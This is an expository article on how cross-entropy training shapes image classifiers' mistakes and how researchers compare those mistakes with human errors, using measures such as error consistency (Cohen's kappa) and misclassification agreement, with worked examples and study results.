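# Do Standard Training Objectives Give Image Classifiers Human-Like Error Patterns?

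## Image classifiers, their training and what counts as an error

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as "dog", "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute their output through a long chain of arithmetic that depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a network, engineers run it on a large collection of labelled images while an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters until the outputs mostly match the labels. The best classifiers now match or beat people in accuracy on standard test photographs.

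Two equally accurate observers can make very different mistakes. If each gets 90 images out of 100 right, they may share all ten errors or none, and one may mistake dogs for cats where the other mistakes dogs for trucks. Asking whether the usual way of training leads to human-like mistakes requires knowing what that training rewards.

### From pixels to probabilities

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three if the image is in colour. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) starts with a small example, a greyscale image of two by two pixels and three possible classes. To score each class, the classifier multiplies each of the four pixel values by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Three classes therefore need twelve weights and three constants. A modern network has many more layers of computation between the pixels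 and the scores, but it still produces one score per class.

Scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of class i and pᵢ its probability. Suppose a photograph of a dog produces the scores 1.386 for dog, 1.609 for cat and 0 for truck. The exponentials are about 4, 5 and 1, which add up to 10, so the probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The classifier picks the class with the highest probability, so it wrongly answers "cat".

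### What cross-entropy rewards

Training needs the label in numerical form too. The usual choice is a one-hot label, a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 everywhere else. With the classes in the order dog, cat, truck, the label "dog" becomes (1, 0, 0). *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), another textbook, points out that numbering the classes 1, 2, 3 and so on would place class 2 closer to class 3 than to class 4, and a model might exploit this meaningless order. One-hot labels avoid this because any two different ones are exactly √2 apart. However, they also leave out any real similarity between classes, since "dog" is as far from "cat" as it is from "truck".

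The standard loss function, cross-entropy, compares the label y with the predicted probabilities p:

L = −Σⱼ yⱼ ln pⱼ

With a one-hot label, every term in the cross-entropy sum is zero except the one for the correct class, so the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives that class. The loss is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9 and 4.605 when it is 0.01.

Now take two predictions for the dog photograph:

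| Prediction | Dog | Cat | Truck | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards cat | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −ln 0.4 = 0.916 |
| Leaning towards truck | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −ln 0.4 = 0.916 |

Most people would find "cat" the more forgivable answer. The loss on a single image is the same for both, because it depends only on the probability assigned to dog, not on which wrong classes hold the rest. Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal*, attribute classifiers' more bewildering mistakes to this property and write that cross-entropy "penalizes all misclassifications equally". Taken literally, that is a little too strong, since a wrong answer that leaves only 0.1 for dog gives a loss of 2.303, far more than one that leaves 0.4.

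The corrections made during training also don't depend on how absurd an error is. Training uses gradient descent. The program takes a small batch of images, computes their average loss, works out how a slight change in each parameter would alter that loss (the gradient), and moves every parameter a short step in the direction that lowers it. The update is w ← w − ηg, where w is the parameters, g the gradient and η the step size. The program then repeats this with the next batch, usually going through the whole collection many times. For cross-entropy with softmax, the gradient with respect to each class score is the predicted probability minus the label. The cat-leaning prediction gives −0.6 for dog, +0.5 for cat and +0.1 for truck, so the step pushes the dog score up and the other two down, cat more than truck. For the truck-leaning prediction, the cat and truck corrections are swapped.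 In both cases, the push on each wrong class is proportional to its predicted probability, with nothing added for "truck" because it is the more absurd answer.

A trained network may still confuse dogs with cats more often than with trucks, because it processes all images with the same parameters and photographs of dogs have more in common with photographs of cats. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, cross-entropy should recover the true probability of each class given the image. If 60% of the training images with a certain furry blur are labelled "dog" and 40% "cat", the average loss is lowest when the network outputs exactly those proportions. Resemblance between classes can thus enter through the data even though no single label contains it. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* adds that in practice the predicted probabilities can be far from the true ones,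 especially for complex models, so how much of the resemblance appears in the network's outputs has to be measured.

### The training objective and its rivals

A training objective consists of a loss function and the targets it is computed against, and either can change without the other. A researcher can keep one-hot labels and weight some mistakes more heavily in the loss, or keep cross-entropy and replace each one-hot label with a soft label that spreads probability over several classes.

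The rule that picks the final answer is not part of the training objective, but changing it can change a classifier's errors without retraining. Suppose that confusing two animals carries a penalty of 1 and confusing an animal with a truck carries a penalty of 10. A classifier that outputs 0.30 for dog, 0.25 for cat and 0.45 for truck would normally answer "truck", with an expected penalty of 5.5. Answering "dog" has an expected penalty of 4.75, so a user who wants to minimize the expected penalty should choose "dog".

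Three other things also shape a classifier's mistakes, and each offers a rival explanation whenever those mistakes differ from people's.

The training data affects which errors a network makes. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a network on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, then tested it on uniform noise, which looks much the same to people. The network performed at chance. The same kind of network did better than people on uniform noise when it had uniform noise in its training images.

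Architecture, the layout of the network's computations, is another factor. Its effect is hard to isolate because new models tend to differ from older ones in several ways at once. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, differs from an ordinary classifier in its objective, its architecture and the size of its training set (400 million images). If CLIP's errors look more human, we can't tell from that alone which of the three is responsible. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared 52 models to separate the effects of these factors.

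Input resolution can affect how human-like a classifier's errors are. Imagen, an image-generating model that researchers also used as a classifier, shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels. Its errors were unusually human-like, and its generative objective seemed a natural explanation. However, *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports that a CLIP-type model, which has no generative objective, agreed with people more than Imagen did when its test images were shrunk or blurred, with no change to its training.

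### The images and the human experiment

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of images. ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1,000 classes, about 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images for testing. The classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, and they are often very specific, with more than a hundred for breeds of dog alone. CIFAR-10 is far smaller and has broader classes. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The test set is small enough to make it practical to collect many human judgments for every image.

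It is hard to compare people with an ImageNet classifier because few people can keep 1,000 classes in mind, and most will say "dog" where the label is "German shepherd". For their 2018 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues grouped a subset of the ImageNet classes into 16 everyday categories: five kinds of animal (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six other objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). Participants chose one of the 16 with a mouse click. For a network, the researchers added up the softmax probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in each category and took the category with the largest sum as its answer.

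The task is also fast. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), an earlier account of the procedure, gives the timing of each trial: a fixation square for 300 milliseconds, the image for 200, a mask of visual noise for 200, and then 1,500 milliseconds to answer. The short exposure and the mask are meant to make the comparison fair. The networks pass information only forward, from pixels to scores, whereas the brain also has many feedback connections, and the mask limits what feedback can contribute. The human results therefore come from people who saw each image only briefly. People with longer to look might make fewer mistakes, or different ones.

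The 2018 study showed different images to different people, so its data can be used to compare their accuracy but not to check whether two people fail on the same image. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues therefore showed the same images to several people, with 90 people and 85,120 trials in total. They used 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, and blurred or noisy photographs, because people get nearly all clean photographs right, which leaves few errors to compare.

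### An error is a disagreement with a label

Counting errors requires correct labels, so it matters how ImageNet's images were labeled. Its makers typed class names into search engines and collected the results. They then showed paid online workers a grid of images for one class and asked which contained an object of that class. The workers never chose between classes and did not know what the other classes were. An ImageNet label therefore means that a majority of workers agreed the object was somewhere in the picture, not that the label is the best single description of the picture.

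In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) measured the consequences on 10,000 validation images, ten per class. For each image, they collected candidate labels from the guesses of ten models, added the official label, and had workers remove the poor ones. New workers then picked one label for each distinct object and one for the main object. More than a fifth of the images (2,156) contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. In 650 of those, most workers chose a main object other than the official one. In a typical case, the official label is "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, but people choose the military uniform.

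Some apparent errors disappear under this treatment. When only the official label counted as correct, accuracy on images with several objects was about ten points lower than average. The gap nearly disappeared when Tsipras and colleagues accepted the label of any object in the image. Some classes are also near-duplicates, such as "laptop computer" and "notebook computer", and no model did much better than chance at telling such pairs apart.

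Correct answers can also be misleading. On the 650 images where people saw a different main object from the one in the official label, the networks still gave the official label far more often than they would have by choosing randomly among the objects. They had presumably learned patterns in the dataset, for instance that uniforms are common in "pickelhaube" pictures while the helmets are rare in "military uniform" ones. Scoring against the official labels counts such an answer as correct and a person's answer of "uniform" as an error.

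A larger and more recent audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), gives higher estimates. Seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 validation images with the help of model suggestions. Volkov and colleagues judge about 12% of the original labels incorrect, including the 3.8% of images with no object from any ImageNet class, and they find several valid labels on 33.3% of images. Earlier audits had put that last share between 11% and 21.6%, and Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to their own initial policy of labelling everything visible. Estimates of wrong labels also vary, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that about 20% of labels are wrong. There is probably no single true figure, because it depends on how small an object can be and still count, and on where one class ends and the next begins.

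Correcting the labels raises some models' scores more than others. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that handles text and images, rises from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, the strongest supervised classifier in the comparison, rises only from 91.33% to 91.38%. Every model would be expected to gain, since the new labels accept more answers. EVA-02's gain was most likely offset by losses on images where it had reproduced a mistake in the old labels, because a network trained on labels also learns the labellers' habits. The 16-category experiment avoids disputes over breeds and synonyms, but a photograph can still contain objects from two categories, such as a car and a dog.

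### Human-like, explicable and predictable errors

A classifier's mistakes can differ from a person's in several ways. It may fail on images that people find easy. Researchers measure this with error consistency, which is how much two observers agree, beyond chance, on which images they get right and wrong. Its wrong answers may also seem absurd. Olmo and colleagues call a misclassification explicable when people find it reasonable, and they assume that people judge this by how close the answer is in meaning to the true class, so calling a dog a "cat" is explicable but calling it an "airplane" is not. Finally, its mistakes may be hard to predict. An error is predictable if people can foresee it before they see the output, which matters most to someone who must decide when to rely on the classifier.

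A hypothetical classifier for dogs, cats and trucks shows how the three differ. It labels heavily blurred dogs "truck", and it labels small long-haired dogs on sofas "cat", even in sharp pictures. People also misidentify the blurred dogs, but they guess "cat", so the classifier errs on the same images as people while giving an answer that seems senseless to them. People recognize the dogs on sofas, so the classifier's errors there don't match theirs, but they can see how a small furry animal on a cushion might be mistaken for a cat.

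Whether a person can predict either mistake depends partly on how many examples they have seen. A newcomer would probably expect the classifier to have trouble with the blurred pictures, but not to answer "truck", and would expect no trouble with the sofas. After seeing twenty examples of each kind, the same person could predict both mistakes, including the answer "truck", although the classifier has not changed and "truck" is no more reasonable an answer than before.

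## How the errors of people and classifiers are compared

Researchers have several measures of how similar a classifier's errors are to people's. The coarsest uses only the number of correct answers. Finer measures also use the image on which each error occurred, the wrong label, or the direction of each confusion.

### Accuracy and confusion matrices

Accuracy, the coarsest measure, does not show which images two observers get wrong or what they answer instead. A confusion matrix is a more detailed table, with a row for each true class and a column for each possible answer. Each cell holds the share of images of that class that received that answer, and correct answers lie on the diagonal. If a person calls 15% of dogs "cat" and a network calls 15% of dogs "truck", their accuracy on dogs may be equal, but their "dog" rows differ.

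Early studies compared these matrices in several ways. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* subtracted one matrix from the other, cell by cell, to find the classes on which people and a network differed. *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (2015) reduced the comparison to a single number, one minus a normalised distance between the two matrices. This number is hard to interpret when both observers are accurate, because nearly all the answers lie on the diagonal and the matrices look alike whatever the errors are. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) therefore removed the diagonal and correlated only the errors.

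A confusion matrix pools all the images of a class, even when its diagonal is removed. Suppose two observers see the same 100 dogs and each calls 20 of them "cat". Their matrices are identical even if they never mislabeled the same dog. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) argued that this pooling discards the most useful evidence. They drew on the psychologist David Green, who had proposed in the 1960s that a theory of perception should predict responses to individual stimuli, not only averages.

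### Error consistency

Their alternative, error consistency, requires two observers who have classified the same images. It uses only whether each observer classified each image correctly, so the number of classes doesn't matter. Observers can see the images in different orders, and human participants should, because if they all saw the same sequence, they would make errors on the same images near the end simply because they were tired.

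The simplest measure of agreement would be the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. The trouble is that accurate observers agree often by chance. If observer 1 is right with probability p₁ and observer 2 with probability p₂, and their errors are unrelated, both are right with probability p₁p₂ and both are wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The expected agreement is the sum:

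expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If two observers are each 80% correct and their errors are independent, they will both be right on about 64 images out of 100 and both be wrong on about 4, so they will agree on about 68.

Subtracting the expected agreement from the observed agreement leaves the part that chance does not explain. The largest value this excess could take is 1 − expected, the gap between chance and perfect agreement. Dividing one by the other gives Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 for agreement between human raters:

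κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A κ of 1 means that the observers err on exactly the same images, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less. With 100 images and 20 errors each, everything depends on how many errors the two observers share:

| Shared errors | Both right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0 |
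| 5 | 65 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 72 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 1 |

We would expect four shared errors by chance alone, since 20% of 20 is 4. Five shared errors could easily be luck, but twelve would be very unlikely if the observers' errors were unrelated.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) give κ a more concrete meaning. They prove that if observer 2 copies observer 1's result (right or wrong) on some share of the images and otherwise errs independently, with the same overall accuracy, then κ equals the share copied. In the example, copying half the results would carry over 10 of observer 1's 20 errors. Observer 2 would independently err on 20% of the other 10, adding 2 more, for a total of 12 shared errors and a κ of 0.50.

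### Unequal accuracy puts a cap on κ

The chance correction does not make κ independent of accuracy. Suppose a person gets 80 images out of 100 right and a model gets 95 right. The closest possible match is one where all five of the model's errors fall among the person's 20. The two still disagree on the remaining 15, so observed agreement cannot exceed 0.85. In general, the maximum is 1 − |p₁ − p₂|. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, and the highest possible κ is therefore

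κ = (0.85 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77) = 0.08 / 0.23 ≈ 0.35

This model makes only mistakes that the person also makes, but it scores lower than a model with 80% accuracy that shares 12 of the person's errors and makes 8 that the person doesn't make.

κ between a perfect model and a person who makes some errors is always 0, because observed and expected agreement both equal the person's accuracy. If that accuracy is 0.80, for example, expected agreement is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group parts of a scene, shows that κ between a model and a panel of people is a rescaled covariance between the model's result on each image and the share of people who get that image right. A perfect model's results don't vary, so this covariance is 0. If both observers are perfect, κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

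A large difference in accuracy keeps κ low. In one of the experiments that Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann analysed, people classified about 87% of line drawings correctly on average, while ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified 14% correctly. The highest κ that these two accuracies allow is about 0.05, so κ would have been low whatever the network's errors looked like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) plots κ against its theoretical maximum and concludes that low values between people and models come at least partly from differences in accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues had already written in 2020 that κ "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it".

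A low κ can therefore mean that a model fails on different images, or that it fails much more or much less often than people. Both are real differences, but only one concerns which images are hard. Klein and colleagues separate them by extending the copying model to observers of unequal accuracy. If the reference observer has accuracy a and the other has accuracy b, then

κ = (share copied) × 2a(1 − a) / (a + b − 2ab)

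The fraction equals 1 when a is 0.5, so if people get half the images right, κ is again the share of their results that the model copies, whatever the model's accuracy. The cap still applies, so a model that is right 80% of the time can copy at most 40% of the results of people who are right half the time. Klein and colleagues recommend such a design for this reason, although their rule of thumb for experiments is an accuracy of about 75%, and never above 90%. These recommendations conflict somewhat, because at 75%, κ no longer equals the share copied when a model's accuracy differs from people's.

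### Comparing the wrong answers

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer an observer gives. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems with almost the same accuracy, one that calls bears cats and another that calls them books. The two could fail on exactly the same bears and so have a κ of 1, though most people would find only the first system reasonable.

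Xu and colleagues propose misclassification agreement to capture this difference. They keep only the images that both observers get wrong and apply Cohen's κ to the labels the observers chose:

MA = (observed label agreement − expected label agreement) / (1 − expected label agreement)

The expected value comes from how often each observer uses each wrong label. Suppose the 12 shared errors in the earlier example were all on images of dogs, and each observer answered "cat" six times, "bear" three times and "truck" three times. If they chose independently, they would give the same label with probability 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. If they actually gave the same label on 8 of the 12 images, observed agreement would be 0.667 and misclassification agreement would be (0.667 − 0.375) / 0.625, or about 0.47. If one observer always answered "cat" and the other always answered "truck", misclassification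 agreement would be 0, but error consistency would still be 0.50.

The measure uses only the images that both observers get wrong, so it is based on very few images when accuracy is high. Two unrelated observers who are each 95% correct share on average one error in 400 images. The measure also doesn't separate agreement about particular images from agreement about classes. If both observers call every misidentified dog "cat" and every misidentified car "truck", they agree on every shared error. This raises their score because the expected value pools all the classes, though the agreement may reflect only these two general habits.

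Xu and colleagues calculated error consistency and misclassification agreement for many pairs of observers, and many of those pairs scored high on one measure and low on the other. High error consistency with low misclassification agreement occurred mostly on heavily distorted images, where accuracy was low, and the opposite pattern occurred mostly on easy images. Xu and colleagues advise against relying on either measure alone.

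Often no two observers have seen the same images, or only confusion matrices survive from an old experiment. For these cases Xu and colleagues define class-level error divergence. They take each observer's confusion matrix, set the diagonal to zero, and turn each row into a probability distribution over wrong answers, after adding 0.5 to every count so that no probability is zero. They then compare matching rows with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions P and Q lie from their average M:

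JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If one observer's errors on dogs are 80% "cat" and 20% "truck" and the other's are the reverse, the average distribution is 50% "cat" and 50% "truck", and the divergence is about 0.28 (leaving out the added 0.5). The final score is a weighted sum of the divergences for each row, with more weight on classes where the observers made more errors. Like any measure built on confusion matrices, it cannot show whether two observers misclassified the same image.

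An observer can also confuse two classes more often in one direction than in the other, for example by calling 20% of dogs "cat" but only 5% of cats "dog". *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) measures this imbalance in three ways. All three use a confusion matrix C, in which Cᵢⱼ is the share of images of class i that receive the answer j. Breadth is the share of class pairs (120 pairs for 16 classes) for which Cᵢⱼ and Cⱼᵢ differ. Strength is the average size of the difference among those unequal pairs, to which the dog and cat example would contribute 0.15. Global asymmetry combines breadth and strength in one number. It is the size of the difference between the matrix and its mirror image, divided by the size of the matrix, with the diagonal left out of both. It is 0 when all confusions are balanced and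 about 1.41 when every confusion runs one way only.

Many slight imbalances and a few severe ones can give the same global asymmetry, but breadth and strength distinguish them. Error consistency can also miss this difference, and the models that scored as most human-like on that measure still had much narrower asymmetries than people. Breadth, however, depends on the number of trials, because it counts any difference, however tiny, and fewer pairs are exactly equal when an experiment has more trials. Caglar and colleagues found lower breadth for individual people than for the pooled group and attributed this to the smaller number of trials, not to a difference in strategy.

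These measures compare one observer's answers with another's, and an answer counts as human-like only if people gave it. None of them records whether a wrong answer is reasonable, so two observers who both call dogs "truck" agree perfectly.

### How precise a measured κ is

Most human experiments use a few hundred images per condition, and a handful of images can shift κ noticeably. In the example with 20 errors each, one more shared error raises κ by 0.06. Yet for a long time researchers reported κ without any measure of uncertainty.

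Klein and colleagues add a confidence interval to κ by bootstrapping, a method that estimates how much a result would vary if the experiment used a different sample of images. For an experiment with N images, a program draws N of them at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates κ for this set, then repeats the process thousands of times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the values is the confidence interval. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, which is roughly the size of the gap between people and machines that researchers want to detect. Klein and colleagues suggest using at least 1,000 images per observer.

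When an observer is highly accurate, the estimates of κ are too low on average as well as uncertain. If an observer errs on only two images out of 100, for example, some of the resampled sets contain neither image, and κ for those sets is 0 by definition.

Klein and colleagues applied the method to the 2021 experiments with altered images, now a public benchmark called model-vs-human. The benchmark calculates κ between a model and each person within each condition (one kind of alteration at one strength), then averages over people, then over strengths, then over kinds of alteration. They repeated this whole calculation 10,000 times with the bootstrap. People still agreed with each other more than any model agreed with people, so the gap between people and machines is probably real. The order of the models is less certain, because each model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'.

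The data can still distinguish the top of the ranking from the bottom, but not most models from those next to them. Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, averaged 0.88 between the original ranking and the resampled ones. About 94% of pairs therefore kept their order (Klein and colleagues give 88%, but that is the value of τ). On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their resemblance to the brain and uses the same human data, one model was clearly first, and any other model in the top ten could have been second.

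### The human ceiling and the best possible score

A κ of 0.3 between a model and people is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. People don't agree perfectly, because they blink, lose concentration and press the wrong key, and because they differ in eyesight and experience. The usual reference is therefore the human ceiling, the average κ between pairs of people, which is 0.43 on the model-vs-human benchmark.

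Agreement can vary widely between pairs of people. The ten people in *More Accurate, Less Human* had an average κ of 0.489, but the 45 possible pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. The ceiling also depends on the task and on viewing time, so a ceiling from one experiment cannot be used for another. In *HumanVQA* (2026), where people answered questions about images, κ between one participant and the consensus of the others was 0.63 and 0.51 in two of the conditions, but 0.37 and 0.39 in the conditions with brief viewing.

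A model can exceed the human ceiling, because its errors can match each person's more closely than people's errors match each other's. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each get 20 out of 100 images wrong. Only Anna and Ben get the first ten wrong, only Anna and Carla get the next ten wrong, and only Ben and Carla get the ten after that wrong. Any two people share 10 errors, so κ between them is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38. Now take a model that gets all 30 of these images wrong and the rest right. It shares all 20 of each person's errors and makes 10 that the person doesn't. Observed agreement with each person is 0.90 and expected agreement is 0.62, so κ is (0.90 − 0.62) / 0.38, or about 0.74.

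The model matches the group more closely than a typical member does because it errs wherever most people err and lacks each person's individual quirks. *More Accurate, Less Human* raises this concern about its own ceiling and therefore also compares models with the most typical person on the panel, whose κ with the panel was 0.616, well above the average for pairs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) estimates lower and upper bounds on how well any model could do by treating the participants' majority vote as if it were a model. In the usual version of this method, the vote excludes the person being compared for the lower bound and includes that person for the upper bound.

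Wolff and colleagues calculated the true upper limit for model-vs-human, as background to their experiments with blurred images. They asked which pattern of right and wrong answers would agree best with the people who took part. Trying every pattern is impossible, since even 100 images allow 2¹⁰⁰ of them, but the formula for κ offers a shortcut. Let p be the model's accuracy, q a person's accuracy, and r the share of images that both get right. Then

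κ = 2(r − pq) / (p + q − 2pq)

Fixing the number of images the model gets right also fixes p, so only r depends on which images those are. Each image then adds a fixed amount to the average κ, depending on which people got it right. When all the people are equally accurate, the best choice is the images that the most people got right. The program finds the best choice for every possible number of correct answers and combines the results across the benchmark's 46 conditions.

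The highest possible κ is 0.674, which occurs at an accuracy of 0.67, a little below the human average of 0.72. Above that accuracy, the highest possible agreement falls as accuracy rises, reaching a κ of 0 at perfect accuracy. Wolff and colleagues call this curve the Pareto frontier, where neither accuracy nor agreement can improve without a loss in the other. A benchmark that rewards both accuracy and agreement with people therefore combines two goals that partly conflict.

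The limit of 0.674 is set in hindsight, because the ideal pattern is tailored to the participants' recorded answers, including slips that a model could hardly anticipate without having seen those answers. A realistic target lies between 0.43 and 0.674. To illustrate why a model can exceed the average between people, Wolff and colleagues imagine one person who is always right and another who is always wrong. The example works for raw agreement but not for κ, because any model's κ with either person is 0.

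### Why difficulty has to match

Mixing easy and hard images can make κ positive even when two observers' errors are unrelated among images of the same difficulty. Suppose two observers see 50 clear photographs, which both always get right, and 50 blurred ones, on which each is right 60% of the time and their errors are unrelated. Over all 100 images, both are 80% correct, so expected agreement is 0.68. Observed agreement is 1 on the clear half and 0.52 on the blurred half, an average of 0.76. This gives a κ of 0.25, entirely because both observers find the blurred images harder.

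Calculating κ within each condition, as model-vs-human does, avoids this mistake. Comparing one condition with another is still a problem, because there is no common unit for deciding in advance what level of noise corresponds to a given amount of blur. If a model agrees with people more under noise than under blur, it may handle noise in a more human way, or the noisy images may have been easier.

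Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, solve this by measuring distortion by its effect on people. They convert each participant's accuracy p to a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where raw accuracies bunch together. Their score is Glass's Δ:

Δ = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on undistorted images) / standard deviation on undistorted images

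Suppose people average 95% accuracy on undistorted images, a logit of 2.94, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in logits. If a given level of blur lowers their accuracy to 80%, a logit of 1.39, the score is (1.39 − 2.94) / 0.5, or about −3.1. Any distortion with a similar score is about equally hard for people, even if the images look nothing alike.

On the model-vs-human images, the scores fell into four groups, which Xu and colleagues call reference, near, far and extreme. The extreme group consists of the conditions in which people were at chance, which is about 6% with 16 categories. People barely agreed with each other in those conditions, so low agreement with a model is uninformative, and Xu and colleagues leave them out. For the rest, they divide each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people in the same condition. The order of the main model families changed between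 the near and far groups, so the grouping affects conclusions about models.

Which classes people confused also depended more on difficulty than on the kind of distortion. Xu and colleagues used class-level error divergence to compare people's errors across conditions. Divergence was lower between conditions of similar difficulty than between conditions of different difficulty, with a standardised difference of −0.60, compared with −0.16 when they grouped conditions by kind of distortion. Part of this result may be an artefact, because people make few errors in easy conditions, and the 0.5 added to every count then pulls all the distributions towards a uniform one.

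The scale equalises difficulty only for people. A model may get 95% right on images where people get 60%, in which case the cap on κ still applies. Dropping the conditions with the largest mismatch in accuracy would be unfair, as Klein and colleagues point out, because each model would then face a different test.

### What a given κ says about strategy

Error consistency began as a way to test whether two observers solve a task in the same way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann called similar errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for this. They gave the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which use different procedures but always produce the same sorted list. Two classifiers might likewise fail on the same images for different reasons, one because blur hides an animal's outline and the other because blur hides its fur.

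Equal values of κ are even weaker evidence, because κ measures how much a model's errors overlap with a person's but doesn't identify which errors they share. For example, two models can each share 12 of a person's 20 errors and have the same κ with that person, even though only four of those errors are common to all three.

Two people can use the same strategy without making similar errors. If they use exactly the same strategy on 100 equally difficult images, and random, independent lapses make each of them wrong 20% of the time, κ between them will be about 0. Error consistency can detect a common strategy only if that strategy makes some images reliably harder than others. A low κ between a person and a model is therefore most informative when people agree well with each other on the same images.

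Some evidence links errors to internal processing. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues compared pairs of networks by their errors and by the similarity of their internal activity patterns. Within a given set of images, the two kinds of measure were strongly correlated. The researchers had no matching recordings from human brains, so it is still unknown whether the correlation extends to a person and a network.

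## How the errors of classifiers differ from those of people

### Sixteen networks in 2020

In the 2020 paper that introduced error consistency, Geirhos and colleagues also used it to compare people with the sixteen image classifiers that came with PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks. All sixteen were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and combine the results over many layers, and all were trained on ImageNet. The oldest, AlexNet, dates from 2012.

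People and networks both got about 96% of ordinary photographs right, so most of the evidence came from three sets of altered images: 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 cue-conflict images. Ten people classified each set. A program made each cue-conflict image by giving one object the surface texture of another, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. The correct answer was the object's shape, which in this example is "cat".

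On the cue-conflict images, people agreed with each other well beyond chance about which images were hard, but the networks barely agreed with people:

| Pair | Average κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

The networks agreed with each other more than people did on all three sets of altered images. The highest κ between any two of the sixteen networks was 0.793, for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, even though they differ in depth (121 layers and 18) and in how their layers connect.

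Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet were not reliably more human-like. Accuracy had no detectable relation to κ on cue-conflict images or line drawings. On silhouettes, the more accurate networks agreed with people more, and accuracy explained about a quarter of the variation in κ. On ordinary photographs, the more accurate networks agreed with people less, but only two people had classified the photographs.

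One popular explanation for the difference in errors is that ordinary convolutional networks lack the brain's feedback connections. CORnet-S, which was not one of the sixteen, was a test of this explanation. It is recurrent, meaning that it passes signals through the same layers several times, and its designers had called it the "current best model of the primate ventral visual stream", the brain pathway that recognises objects. Its errors were no closer to people's than those of ResNet-50, and its highest κ with any one person was below the lowest κ between two people. Feedback may still play a role, but adding it in this form made almost no difference.

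Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies. The low values of κ are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the accuracies of people and networks limit how high κ can be. On the cue-conflict images, people chose the shape about 78% of the time and ResNet-50 only 18% of the time. With those accuracies, the highest possible κ is about 0.12, so ResNet-50's κ of 0.068 is more than half the maximum. On silhouettes, where people averaged 75% and the networks 54%, the limit is about 0.56, and networks and people also agreed most on this set.

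The results for cue-conflict images therefore mainly show how seldom networks chose the shape, and show much less about which shapes were hard for them. In a supplementary analysis, a network whose training made it favor shape chose it in 81% of its shape-or-texture decisions, compared with 21% for an ordinary network, and κ rose to 0.195. The comparison between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 doesn't have this problem, since both chose the shape 18% of the time.

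### Children, adults and larger networks

A fairer comparison requires networks that are about as accurate as people on distorted images. Such networks existed by 2022, mostly because developers had used much larger training sets. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2022) compared five networks, trained on between 1.3 million and 3.6 billion images, with nine adults and 146 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15.

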